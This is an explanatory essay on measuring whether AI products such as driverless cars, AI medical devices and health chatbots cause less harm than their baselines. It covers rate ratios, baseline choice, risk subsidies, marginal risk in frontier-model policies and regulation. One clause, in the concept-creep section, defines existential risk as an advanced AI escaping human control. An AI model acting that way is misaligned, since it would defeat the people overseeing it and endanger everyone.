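# Whether AI products can be made safer than the products they replace, and how to measure it

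## What it means for an AI product to be safer

AI products now drive taxis, suggest diagnoses to doctors and answer questions that people might otherwise have asked a nurse or a search engine. Developers often claim that these products are safer than what they replace, and regulators and researchers have made similar claims about some of them. Every such claim compares the harm from the AI product with the harm from a baseline, which may be human work, an older product or some other situation. The same product can be safer than one baseline and less safe than another.

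Calling an AI product "safer" can mean three different things. The design claim is that the product could cause less harm than the baseline if its makers built it well. Reasoning about how the product works can support this claim before any copies are sold. The per-use claim is that a particular product, used by its real users, does cause less harm per mile driven, patient seen or conversation held. Supporting this claim requires records of actual use, or a trial that closely resembles it. The total-harm claim is that introducing the product reduces harm across society, which depends on how much people use it and what they would have done otherwise.

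Different claims about safety are easy to confuse. An engineer may be right that software never drives drunk, even if the marketing department is wrong that the company's cars crash less and a minister is wrong that fewer people will die on the roads.

### Harm, risk and rates

The vocabulary for testing these claims comes from safety engineering and epidemiology. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a hot stove is a hazard even when nobody touches it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether something goes wrong during that exposure, and whether they can then avoid or limit the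 harm. A product can therefore lower risk at several points. For example, a car that detects a pedestrian sooner is less likely to hit them, and if it still does, having braked to half its speed makes the injury less severe.

Exposure is the amount of use over which harm is counted, in units such as miles, patient visits or conversations. (Epidemiologists use the word more loosely, and the textbook chapter *Measures of Risk* applies it to mosquito bites, age and occupation.) Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and dividing the AI product's rate by the baseline's rate gives the rate ratio. A rate ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.5 means half as much harm per unit of use, and 2 means twice as much.

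The choice of exposure unit can change the result of a safety comparison. In a teaching example from the ERIC Notebook (2015), 60 people in one group of 200 fell ill over 175 person-years of observation, and 25 in another group of 200 fell ill over 188 person-years. Illness was about 2.6 times as frequent in the first group when measured per person-year, and 2.4 times as frequent when measured per person.

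A rate ratio alone does not show that the product caused the difference in harm, because the compared groups may differ in other ways that also affect harm. This is called confounding. For example, when surgeons in Maryland took up keyhole gallbladder removal around 1990, fewer patients died after keyhole operations than after open ones. But *Surgical Rates and Operative Mortality for Open and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Maryland* also reports that the keyhole patients tended to be younger and were less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder, so many of them would probably have done better under either technique. After statistical adjustment, the odds of death after keyhole surgery were still only 0.22 times those after open surgery (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.37). Confounding therefore seems not to explain the whole gap, although adjustment can only account for differences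 that were recorded.

Researchers often can't count a harm directly because it is rare, slow to appear or unreported, so they use a surrogate outcome, something easier to measure that stands in for it. In clinical trials, a surrogate replaces a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", and researchers need scientific grounds for expecting it to predict that outcome, according to ACRP's *Surrogate Endpoint*, a glossary entry from a clinical research association. A doctor's rating of the errors in a chatbot's medical advice, for example, is a surrogate for illness among the people who follow the advice, and the ratings may improve without any drop in illness.

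### Less harm per use, more harm in total

Suppose that courier firms in a town make 1 million deliveries a year with human drivers, and their vans injure 20 people a year. The firms switch to AI-driven vans, which injure 10 people per million deliveries. The rate ratio is 0.5, so the AI-driven vans are safer per delivery. But automated delivery is also cheap, so people order more. Deliveries triple to 3 million a year, and the vans injure 30 people a year, up from 20.

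The change in total harm is the rate ratio (the new product's harm per use divided by the old product's) multiplied by the growth in use. If a product causes half the harm per use but is used three times as much, total harm rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Total harm stays the same when use grows by a factor of 1 divided by the rate ratio, so a product that halves harm per use lowers the total only if use less than doubles.

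That sum counts only the injuries caused by the vans. If the 2 million extra deliveries replaced shopping trips by car that used to injure 16 people a year, the town's yearly injuries fell from 36 to 30, and the total-harm claim is true. If the extra deliveries replaced nothing, the claim is false. The town might still reasonably keep the vans in that case, since 3 million deliveries are worth more to people than 1 million, but it could not defend them by saying they had reduced injuries.

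American roads closely matched the invented case between 1946 and 1970. The Federal Highway Administration's long-run table, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), shows that deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 9.35 to 4.85, a rate ratio of 0.52. But Americans drove 3.3 times as many miles in 1970 as in 1946, so annual deaths rose from 31,874 to 53,816. By 2024, miles had roughly tripled again, but the rate had fallen by three quarters, to 1.19, and annual deaths had dropped to 39,254. (Since 1976 the table has left out people who die more than 30 days after a crash, which slightly lowers the later figures.) In the Maryland gallbladder operations, deaths per operation fell by a third between 1989 and 1992, from 0.84% to 0.56%, but the number of deaths did not change significantly because surgeons operated more often.

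For self-driving cars, the growth in use is still mostly a forecast. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI's environmental costs, cites estimates that automation would increase household driving miles by 2% to 47%. If automated cars did all of that driving, almost any improvement per mile would still reduce total harm after a 2% increase. After a 47% increase, total harm would fall only if the rate ratio were below about 0.68.

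### How AI could lower harm, and how it could add harm

There are good arguments that AI products can be designed to be safer than the products they replace. Software does not get tired, drunk or bored, so it can handle the thousandth case as carefully as the first. When a person makes a mistake at work, mainly that person learns from it, but a company that finds a fault in its software can send the fix to every copy.

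AI can also serve as a second check on human work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards working with an AI that catches 60%. A hazard gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone, so adding an AI that is worse than the person at catching hazards still cuts the number missed by more than half.

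This result depends heavily on the assumption that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. If the hazards that the person misses are also hard for the AI, because both are working from the same blurred scan or looking down the same dark street, the gain shrinks. If the AI misses every one of them, the gain disappears. The calculation also assumes that the person stays as careful as before. If the person comes to rely on the AI and catches only 50% of hazards instead of 80%, the joint failure rate rises to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, the same as the person's original failure rate without the AI.

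People do overtrust AI products in this way. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of reported AI incidents, describes voice-recognition software that the testing company ETS used to detect stand-ins in an English test for immigrants to Britain. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which should have discredited it immediately. ETS required two staff members to agree before it declared a result invalid, but they still agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas.

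AI products can also make errors that people would not, and repeat them everywhere they are used. An algorithm in Arkansas that allotted hours of home care to people with disabilities mishandled major conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Hoffmann reports that it produced wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. The errors came to light only when a lawsuit forced the agency and the vendor to inspect the software. A careless human assessor would have wronged only the people on one caseload. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting supported by the US National Science Foundation, notes that one bad driver does less harm than a whole fleet whose cars all choose unsafe actions because of one software problem. An update can correct an error in every copy, but a bad update can spread just as widely. Because all the copies can fail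 together, a long run of good results can understate the risk if the rare event that would cause such a failure has not yet happened.

Some harm involves no error, so lowering the error rate would not prevent it. Hoffmann uses "integration harm" for cases in which a system works as intended in a setting it does not suit. For example, search rankings designed to surface popular products put books of vaccine misinformation above accurate ones.

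### Which harms count

All the calculations above require an agreed list of harms, which people who work on AI do not have. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the list has grown, starting from safety science, the engineering tradition behind the standards for cars and industrial control systems. In that tradition, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health mostly means death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

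They then borrow an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 coined the term "concept creep" for the way words for harm come to cover more and more cases. Researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The word later came to include milder acts, even unintended or one-off ones, and behavior in new settings, such as offices and the internet.

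Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has come to cover both larger and smaller harms than it once did. The larger harms include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring tools and damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk, the danger that an advanced AI escapes human control and causes human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The smaller ones include effects on mood and mental wellbeing, as when a chatbot leaves its user anxious or dependent. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that researchers nearly everywhere define the field even more broadly, as the effort to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems.

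The technology is probably only part of the reason that safety now covers more kinds of harm. Fearnley and Habli consider it the main reason, because AI systems adapt to individuals and reach millions of people, and so can do harm that older machines could not. But the 2021 *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, already counted mental, social and economic damage as harm, and even the failure to deliver a benefit, under a definition that applies to ordinary products such as toasters as well as to AI.

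Whether an AI product is safer can depend on which harms count. A driverless taxi might halve injuries per mile but put drivers out of work and film every street it drives through. In the safety-science sense, it is safer than the taxi it replaces. If lost livelihoods and privacy also count, the answer depends on how much weight they get relative to injuries, and a rate ratio can't determine those weights.

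The narrow usage makes safety easier to measure, because police and hospitals record injuries and deaths for both sides of the comparison. But it leaves out any harm that those records don't cover. Hoffmann points out that incident databases cannot easily capture harms that never take the form of a single event, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) focuses on this gap, warning that attention to vivid events hides damage that accumulates through daily use. It offers possible mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful.

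Using "safety" in the wide sense draws attention to such harms. Fearnley and Habli also credit it with forcing developers to specify which harms a safety case covers and for whom. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The drawback is that the word can become meaningless. After the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague definition also makes it easier for a company to present a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the wider meaning is an improvement overall.

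Naming the specific harm being compared can avoid much of this dispute. People can check a claim such as "fewer injuries per mile". ISO/IEC gives similar advice for products in general, preferring "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering", because readers tend to take "safe" as a promise of no risk. A comparison also has to count the same harms for the AI product and the one it replaces. If it includes the bias of an AI hiring tool, its baseline has to include the bias of human recruiters.

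### Safer than before, or safe enough

A rate ratio measures relative safety, which is whether the AI product causes less harm than the baseline. Absolute safety means that the remaining risk is acceptable in itself, not that it is zero. ISO/IEC defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI developers for using the word "safety" more loosely than engineers do. It says that safety engineers have no standard method for assessing "general" safety because the task would be intractable. A product can therefore be judged "acceptably safe" only for a stated use in stated conditions.

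A product can be much safer than the one it replaces and still be unacceptable if the old product was terrible. If the old product was excellent, a slightly less safe replacement may still be acceptable. The baseline also changes over time. A car that killed 5 people per 100 million miles would have had about half the death rate of American traffic in 1946, according to FHWA figures, but more than four times the rate in 2024. Some rules demand a positive risk balance, meaning that an automated vehicle must cause less harm overall than human driving. This is a relative standard, so the more harm human driving causes, the more harm the rules allow.

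Relative safety still helps determine what counts as safe enough. ISO/IEC allows assessors to evaluate a product's risk by comparing it with similar products, and tells them to review the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes further improvement economically feasible. If an AI product causes far less harm than human workers do, at a reasonable price, the level of risk people have long accepted from human workers may no longer be tolerable.

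## Choosing what to compare the AI product with

A rate ratio divides the product's rate of harm by a baseline rate, and there is usually more than one possible baseline. Suppose a carmaker's self-driving cars injure 90 people per 100 million miles. Whether they are safer depends on the baseline, as these invented figures show.

| Baseline | Injuries per 100 million miles | Rate ratio of the AI car |
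|---|---|---|
| Average human driver in an average car | 100 | 0.90 |
| Competent and careful human driver in an average car | 75 | 1.20 |
| Average human driver in the best conventional car on sale | 72 | 1.25 |
| Average human driver in the same car with the software off | 80 | 1.13 |
| Previous version of the software | 120 | 0.75 |
| No car trip at all | 0 | none (division by zero) |

The maker could truthfully advertise the car as 10% safer than the average driver or 25% safer than last year's version. A critic could truthfully reply that it injures 25% more people per mile than the best conventional car.

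### What each baseline is good for

Comparing the AI car with the average human driver shows whether injuries would fall if the car took over a typical share of the driving, which a transport ministry may want to know. But the average includes a lot of bad driving in old cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather, compared with a statistical average driver whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives through snow or drunk. They point out that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a company could gain much of its apparent advantage just by choosing its roads.

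The average also doesn't show how much drivers differ in the harm they cause. Suppose that drunk, distracted or exhausted drivers cover 20% of the miles and cause 40% of the injuries. Everyone else then causes 60 injuries in 80 million miles, or 75 per 100 million. The AI car, at 90 injuries per 100 million miles, is safer than the average driver, but a person who always drives sober and alert would be at more risk in it than when driving an average car.

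The competent and careful driver is a stricter baseline, and it suits a regulator who wants machines to drive as well as the law expects people to. But nobody keeps crash records for careful drivers as a group, so someone has to define this driver using a computer model or a list of good habits, and the definition can be lenient or severe. The comparison also depends on which car the careful driver has. If the new car's brakes and other equipment cut careful drivers' injuries by a fifth, as they do for average drivers in the table, the careful driver in the new car causes 60 injuries per 100 million miles, and the AI car's rate ratio rises to 1.5.

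A buyer needs to know how an AI product compares with the best non-AI product on sale. An AI tool can improve on the way a hospital works now and still do less good than a cheaper conventional tool that the hospital has never tried. This baseline can be too strict if few people can afford the rival product. It can also be too strict because the product with the lowest recorded harm out of twenty probably owes part of that result to luck. "Non-AI" is hard to define for cars, since many automatic braking systems use machine learning to recognise what is in front of the car.

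Comparing the same product with the AI on and off isolates what the AI contributes. In a car, for example, the brakes, the tyres and often the owner stay the same. The comparison is biased if people use the AI on easy roads and switch it off on hard ones. It can also make the AI look better than it is if users have come to depend on it. A doctor who has worked with an AI tool for years may do worse when it breaks down than she did before she had it. The comparison makes no sense for products that can't operate without the AI, such as driverless taxis.

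The previous AI version is the natural baseline for engineers deciding whether to release an update. The two versions tend to have similar users, records and conditions, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the update. But a version that improves on a bad one may still be bad. The invented car injures 25% fewer people than its predecessor did, mainly because its predecessor injured so many.

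### When the alternative is nothing

Developers of health chatbots often compare them with no service, arguing that many people can't see a doctor. This can be the right comparison for those people. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people with worrying symptoms, 40 come to serious harm if they get no advice, 30 if they ask the chatbot and 15 if they phone a nurse. The chatbot's rate ratio is 0.75 compared with no advice and 2 compared with the nurse.

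Which of the two applies depends on what the chatbot's users would otherwise have done. If 800 of the 1,000 would have phoned the nurse and 200 would have done nothing, 20 would have come to harm without the chatbot (12 of the callers and 8 of the others). With it, 30 do, so the chatbot increases harm by 50%. Here it reduces harm only if more than 60% of its users would otherwise have had no advice. To find out what that share is, a developer has to ask the users, or compare places that have the chatbot with places that don't, because testing the chatbot can't reveal it.

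Critics can also misuse the same baseline to make a product look too dangerous. If they compare a car trip with staying at home, any injury on the trip counts as added harm, and no car could pass the test. But people who give up one trip usually make another or go without something they needed.

### How good brakes can hide bad software

In the table, the AI car is safer than the average car but less safe than the same car with its software off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. In their example, automated cars have a 10% lower death rate than the human-driven fleet, even after adjustment for roads, weather and drivers. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which all the automated cars have and many older cars lack. Turning on the driving software makes the car less safe than it would be with a person driving, but the added risk is smaller than the reduction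 from automatic braking.

The invented figures show how the two effects combine. The better-equipped car, driven by a person, injures 80 people per 100 million miles where the average car injures 100, a ratio of 0.8. Switching on the software raises injuries from 80 to 90, a ratio of 1.125. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.9, the 10% improvement in the advertisement. Anyone who sees only the 0.9 will credit the software with that improvement, but the better equipment reduced injuries by 20% and the software halved that reduction.

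Koopman and Widen think software that a person has to supervise could make a car crash more often even while the car compares well with the national average, and they cite a real case. The transport researcher Noah Goodall estimated in 2023 that, after adjustment, early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. Cars with the feature on were still said to be much safer than the American fleet, which had less safety equipment on average. Tesla has used the national average as a baseline for its own driving software. One partial remedy is to compare automated cars with recent human-driven models, as an insurance study of Waymo's driverless taxis did.

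Koopman and Widen suggest that the public might regard a safety claim built on a risk subsidy as a misrepresentation. Such a claim does misrepresent the software, but it may fairly describe the purchase. A driver who trades in an old car for the AI car does become 10% safer, and if she bought it only because it could drive itself, she has the better brakes because of the software. She would be even safer, though, if she never turned the software on.

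### At least as good as the existing system

French railway engineers have a rule called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new train, metro line or signalling system must be no riskier overall than an equivalent system already in service. The European railway standard EN 50126 includes GAMAB as one of several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

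The word "overall" lets engineers accept more risk from one hazard in exchange for less from another. Suppose an old metro line has two deaths a decade from collisions and six from falls onto the track. A driverless replacement with doors along the platform edge has three from collisions and one from falls. The replacement passes because total deaths drop from eight to four, even though deaths from collisions rise. The words "at least" mean that the new line can't be less safe overall than the old one. Once the new line is running, it can serve as the reference for the next line, which makes its level of safety the new minimum.

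Germany's government-appointed ethics commission applied much the same idea to cars in 2017. Koopman and Widen quote its rule that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". German carmakers have since adopted this standard, called positive risk balance, as their main guide to acceptable safety.

GAMAB works well for railways because one metro line is a lot like another. For a new kind of product, somebody has to decide which existing system is equivalent. A driverless taxi could replace a taxi, a private car or a bus. Buses are far safer per passenger mile than cars, so a driverless taxi company will prefer to be compared with cars.

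### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar choice in their safety policies, which set out the capabilities that require extra safeguards. The main worry in these policies is misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Since people carried out cyberattacks before AI models existed, the companies often consider marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline.

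*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for marginal risk. For each route of attack, expected yearly harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. Marginal risk is the total across all routes with AI minus the total at baseline. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so yearly harm is $20 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, yearly harm rises to $45 million, and the model's marginal risk is $25 million a year.

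Now suppose that a rival has already released a nearly equal model, with which criminals make 1,400 attempts and succeed in 3%. Yearly harm is already $42 million. The new model's marginal risk is then only $3 million, even though the model and the criminals are the same.

The companies have not settled on one baseline. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three of them and found that only Google DeepMind's specified a counterfactual, the world "without generative AI". OpenAI's thresholds described what a model could do and named no baseline, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. They also note that OpenAI uses marginal risk to tie its assessment to what other developers do. Its April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces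 the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully as a result.

A good argument for taking rivals into account is that refusing to offer a dangerous capability protects hardly anybody if everyone can already get it, and may send customers to a less careful competitor. But comparing each model with the latest one on the market lets total risk keep rising. If every release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, each company can describe its own contribution as small, even though the risk more than doubles after 15 releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08).

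Suppose only two companies sell models, and either model alone would raise yearly harm from $20 million to $45 million, while having both on sale adds nothing further. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would prevent no harm as long as the other model stays on sale. This comparison therefore attributes to neither company the $25 million of harm a year that they cause together.

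The usual remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the world before capable AI models. If the limit were 20% above that baseline, the 5% steps would exceed the limit at the fourth release. OpenAI's 2025 framework already uses a similar baseline for biological and chemical weapons, comparing the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends more generally that developers compare risks with "appropriate base cases" to tell minimal increases from substantial ones.

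The timing of the choice matters too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard order, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it identifies and measures the risks. A company that picks a new baseline after seeing what a rival has released reverses this order.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure against over time. Researchers can forbid a control group to use AI, but people who are used to it may search the web less skilfully than people did in 2021. The size of the baseline is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A model that raised cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion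 a year by the first estimate and $166 million by the FBI figure. They use the $500 billion as a baseline without AI, but the estimate dates from 2026, when criminals were already using AI, so it probably includes some harm from AI.

For ordinary products, a fixed baseline has the opposite fault of becoming too easy to beat. Cars get safer, so requiring a car only to beat the drivers of 2021 would be a weaker test every year. A baseline that could only move toward less risk would avoid both problems. GAMAB comes close to this when regulators choose the newest comparable system as the reference, although it limits the risk in each system without limiting how many systems are in use.

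### The human driver in the 2026 UN rules

Lawmakers also have to choose baselines, and for automated cars many have chosen a competent and careful human driver. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported. UN Regulation No. 185, under one treaty, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under another, also covers countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own cars.

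Neither version is fully in force as national law. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The global regulation depends on each country's own procedures. Each country should begin a process to adopt all or part of the text, and explain in writing if it can't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

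The central requirement of Regulation No. 185 is that the driving system be, "as a general concept", no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver", but it sets no numerical threshold. The accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this standard. They may model a reference driver, specify how a careful driver behaves, or combine the two, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard by comparing their systems with quite different hypothetical drivers.

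Carmakers objected to this vagueness while the global regulation was still a draft. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their American trade association, complained that the human-driver standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and gives no method for showing equivalence. It also objected to an absolute requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", since stopping distances and other people's mistakes limit what any driver can avoid. The association preferred another standard in the draft, the absence of unreasonable risk.

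That standard is absolute rather than relative to a careful driver, and makers have to argue in a safety case that they have met it. Consumer Reports (2026) points out that "unreasonable risk" is already part of the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety in American law, and that the regulator mostly decides what is unreasonable when it investigates defects and breaches of its standards. The carmakers' preferred wording is therefore no easier to measure, but it doesn't require a comparison with a human driver.

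British law uses two baselines. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the country's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles. The second aim concerns total harm, so a vehicle could meet the first but fail the second if people used it for enough extra journeys.

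The government's legal advisers had earlier put forward three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and an overall record safer than the average driver's. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. In a later consultation, 56% favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for machines with such good sensors. The Department for Transport now proposes to keep it, partly because industry said that nobody could define or measure a higher one. People at public workshops accepted it more readily once they understood that it was stricter than matching the average driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

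Much can go wrong when a careful driver is turned into a computer program. An earlier UN regulation, No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. It includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver to help decide which crashes a person could have prevented. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study of volunteers driving their ordinary routes. In each, another car had cut in sharply ahead and the volunteer had braked in time. They reconstructed the scenes from video and replaced the volunteer with each model in turn.

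One model detects a car once it strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It braked later than the volunteer in 27 of the 38 cases and crashed in three of them, and it never braked in four others. The other model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 cases, often so much earlier that Olleja and colleagues suspected it was overreacting to small sideways movements.

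The sample favours the humans a little, since it excludes crashes and distracted drivers. But only three of the 685 events the researchers drew their cases from were crashes, and a careful driver shouldn't be distracted anyway. A carmaker that used the slower model as its benchmark could pass with a system that brakes later than an ordinary attentive volunteer.

### Medical devices and their predecessors

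The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares most new medical devices with an older device. A manufacturer can get clearance by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question. This often doesn't require a clinical trial. Nearly all AI medical devices on the American market were cleared this way.

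The FDA may have cleared the predicate itself by comparing it with an older device, and so on back to products sold before the law took effect in 1976. The FDA may never have tested the first device in the chain for safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". If each device may differ slightly from its predicate, the last in a long chain may differ greatly from the first, even though every comparison was reasonable.

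AI complicates these chains of predicates because a predicate may contain no AI. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023, *The Lancet Digital Health*) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the task that the AI performed often changed from one device in the chain to the next. Showing equivalence to a conventional device may make sense when the AI does the same measurement faster. It is less informative about errors that only the AI can make, because the predicate's track record doesn't include them.

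Recalls give some evidence of how these devices perform in use, though it is hard to interpret. Muehlematter and colleagues found few recalls that might have involved the AI devices in their sample. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls affecting 60 (about 6%) of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly involved devices with no reported clinical validation.

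The early recalls suggest that comparison with a predicate let through faults that a trial in patients might have caught. They don't show that AI devices are less safe than conventional ones, because that would require comparing their recall rate with that of similar conventional devices in similar use. Recalls are also only an indirect measure of harm, since a maker may recall a device because it injured people or to fix a software bug before anyone is hurt.

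### The design that the maker could have used

After someone has been hurt, American courts often compare the product with a safer design that its maker could have used. In many states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The phrase comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law published in 1998. Courts weigh the injuries that the alternative would have prevented against its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. Some states also allow claims that a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product.

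Under this test, being safer than human drivers is not a complete defence. Suppose that human-driven taxis injure 100 people per 100 million miles and a driverless taxi injures 40, but a cheap extra sensor would have cut that to 30. A pedestrian whom the sensor would have protected may still have a good claim, even though the driverless taxi is much safer than a human driver. The relevant rate ratio compares the driverless taxi without the sensor to the same taxi with it, which is 40 divided by 30, or 1.33.

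The test also limits what an injured person can demand, because the alternative generally has to be another version of the same kind of product. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court observed that two extra wheels and a cab would make a motorcycle safer, but it would no longer be a motorcycle. By the same reasoning, a passenger hurt in a driverless taxi would struggle to argue that the company should have hired a driver. It is less clear how a court would treat a claim that a hospital's AI tool should have asked a doctor to confirm its answer. The court might see that step as a design change or as a return to the product that the AI replaced.

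## Counting harm and use on equal terms

A rate ratio depends on four numbers: harm and use for the AI product, and harm and use for the baseline. If different people collect these numbers under different rules, the ratio may reflect the rules more than the products. Most examples here involve driverless cars, because researchers have spent about a decade working out how to compare these cars' crashes with those of human drivers.

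### What counts as an event

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers typically have to tell the police only about crashes that do at least $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report even those. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from an insurance-funded research institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that a reasonable person might have told the police about only 22% of the crashes companies reported. Comparing all company reports with police records would therefore make automated vehicles look several times worse than they are.

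Researchers also have to decide whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A driverless taxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of automated vehicles, reports that the national rate is 1.8 times as high by vehicle as by crash. A researcher who used the lower figure would turn a true driverless-to-human rate ratio of 0.9 into 1.62.

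Counting only severe events excludes trivial ones, but the measure of severity has to mean the same thing for the AI product and the product it replaces. Many studies treat a crash as serious if a vehicle needed a tow. But companies also tow automated vehicles after light knocks that disable a sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of federal crash reports on automated driving systems (ADS), found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 after which the other vehicle did. Airbag deployment is a better measure because it depends on the impact rather than on company policy.

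A result at one level of severity may not hold at another. Scanlon and colleagues warn that a given percentage drop in minor crashes doesn't imply the same drop in serious ones, which may have different causes. For example, a car that never scrapes a bollard might still misjudge a motorcycle's speed.

When there were too few crashes to measure safety, people often used disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software, as a surrogate outcome. California required companies to report disengagements during testing. A company could lower its count by testing on easy roads or by telling safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, neither of which makes the software safer. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, add that the state defined the requirement too loosely for companies to report consistently.

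The change in a car's speed during a crash is a better surrogate for injury. Researchers can combine it with data on past crashes to estimate the chance that someone was hurt, although these estimates tend to be too high for light impacts.

### How much use there was

The denominator should measure the opportunity for harm. Miles do this fairly well for cars, but driverless taxis often travel empty. If a company's taxis drive 2 million miles, 1.2 million of them with passengers, and injure 3 people, the rate is 1.5 injuries per million miles, or 2.5 per million miles with a passenger aboard.

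A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, so empty driverless cars have an advantage unrelated to good driving. In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had someone in it, 44% of crashes caused an injury, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Whether to adjust for this depends on the question, because an empty car does injure fewer people but also transports nobody.

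Some products have no natural unit of use. If a chatbot's makers redesign it so that people split one long conversation into five short ones, harm per conversation falls by 80%, even though the same people suffer the same harm.

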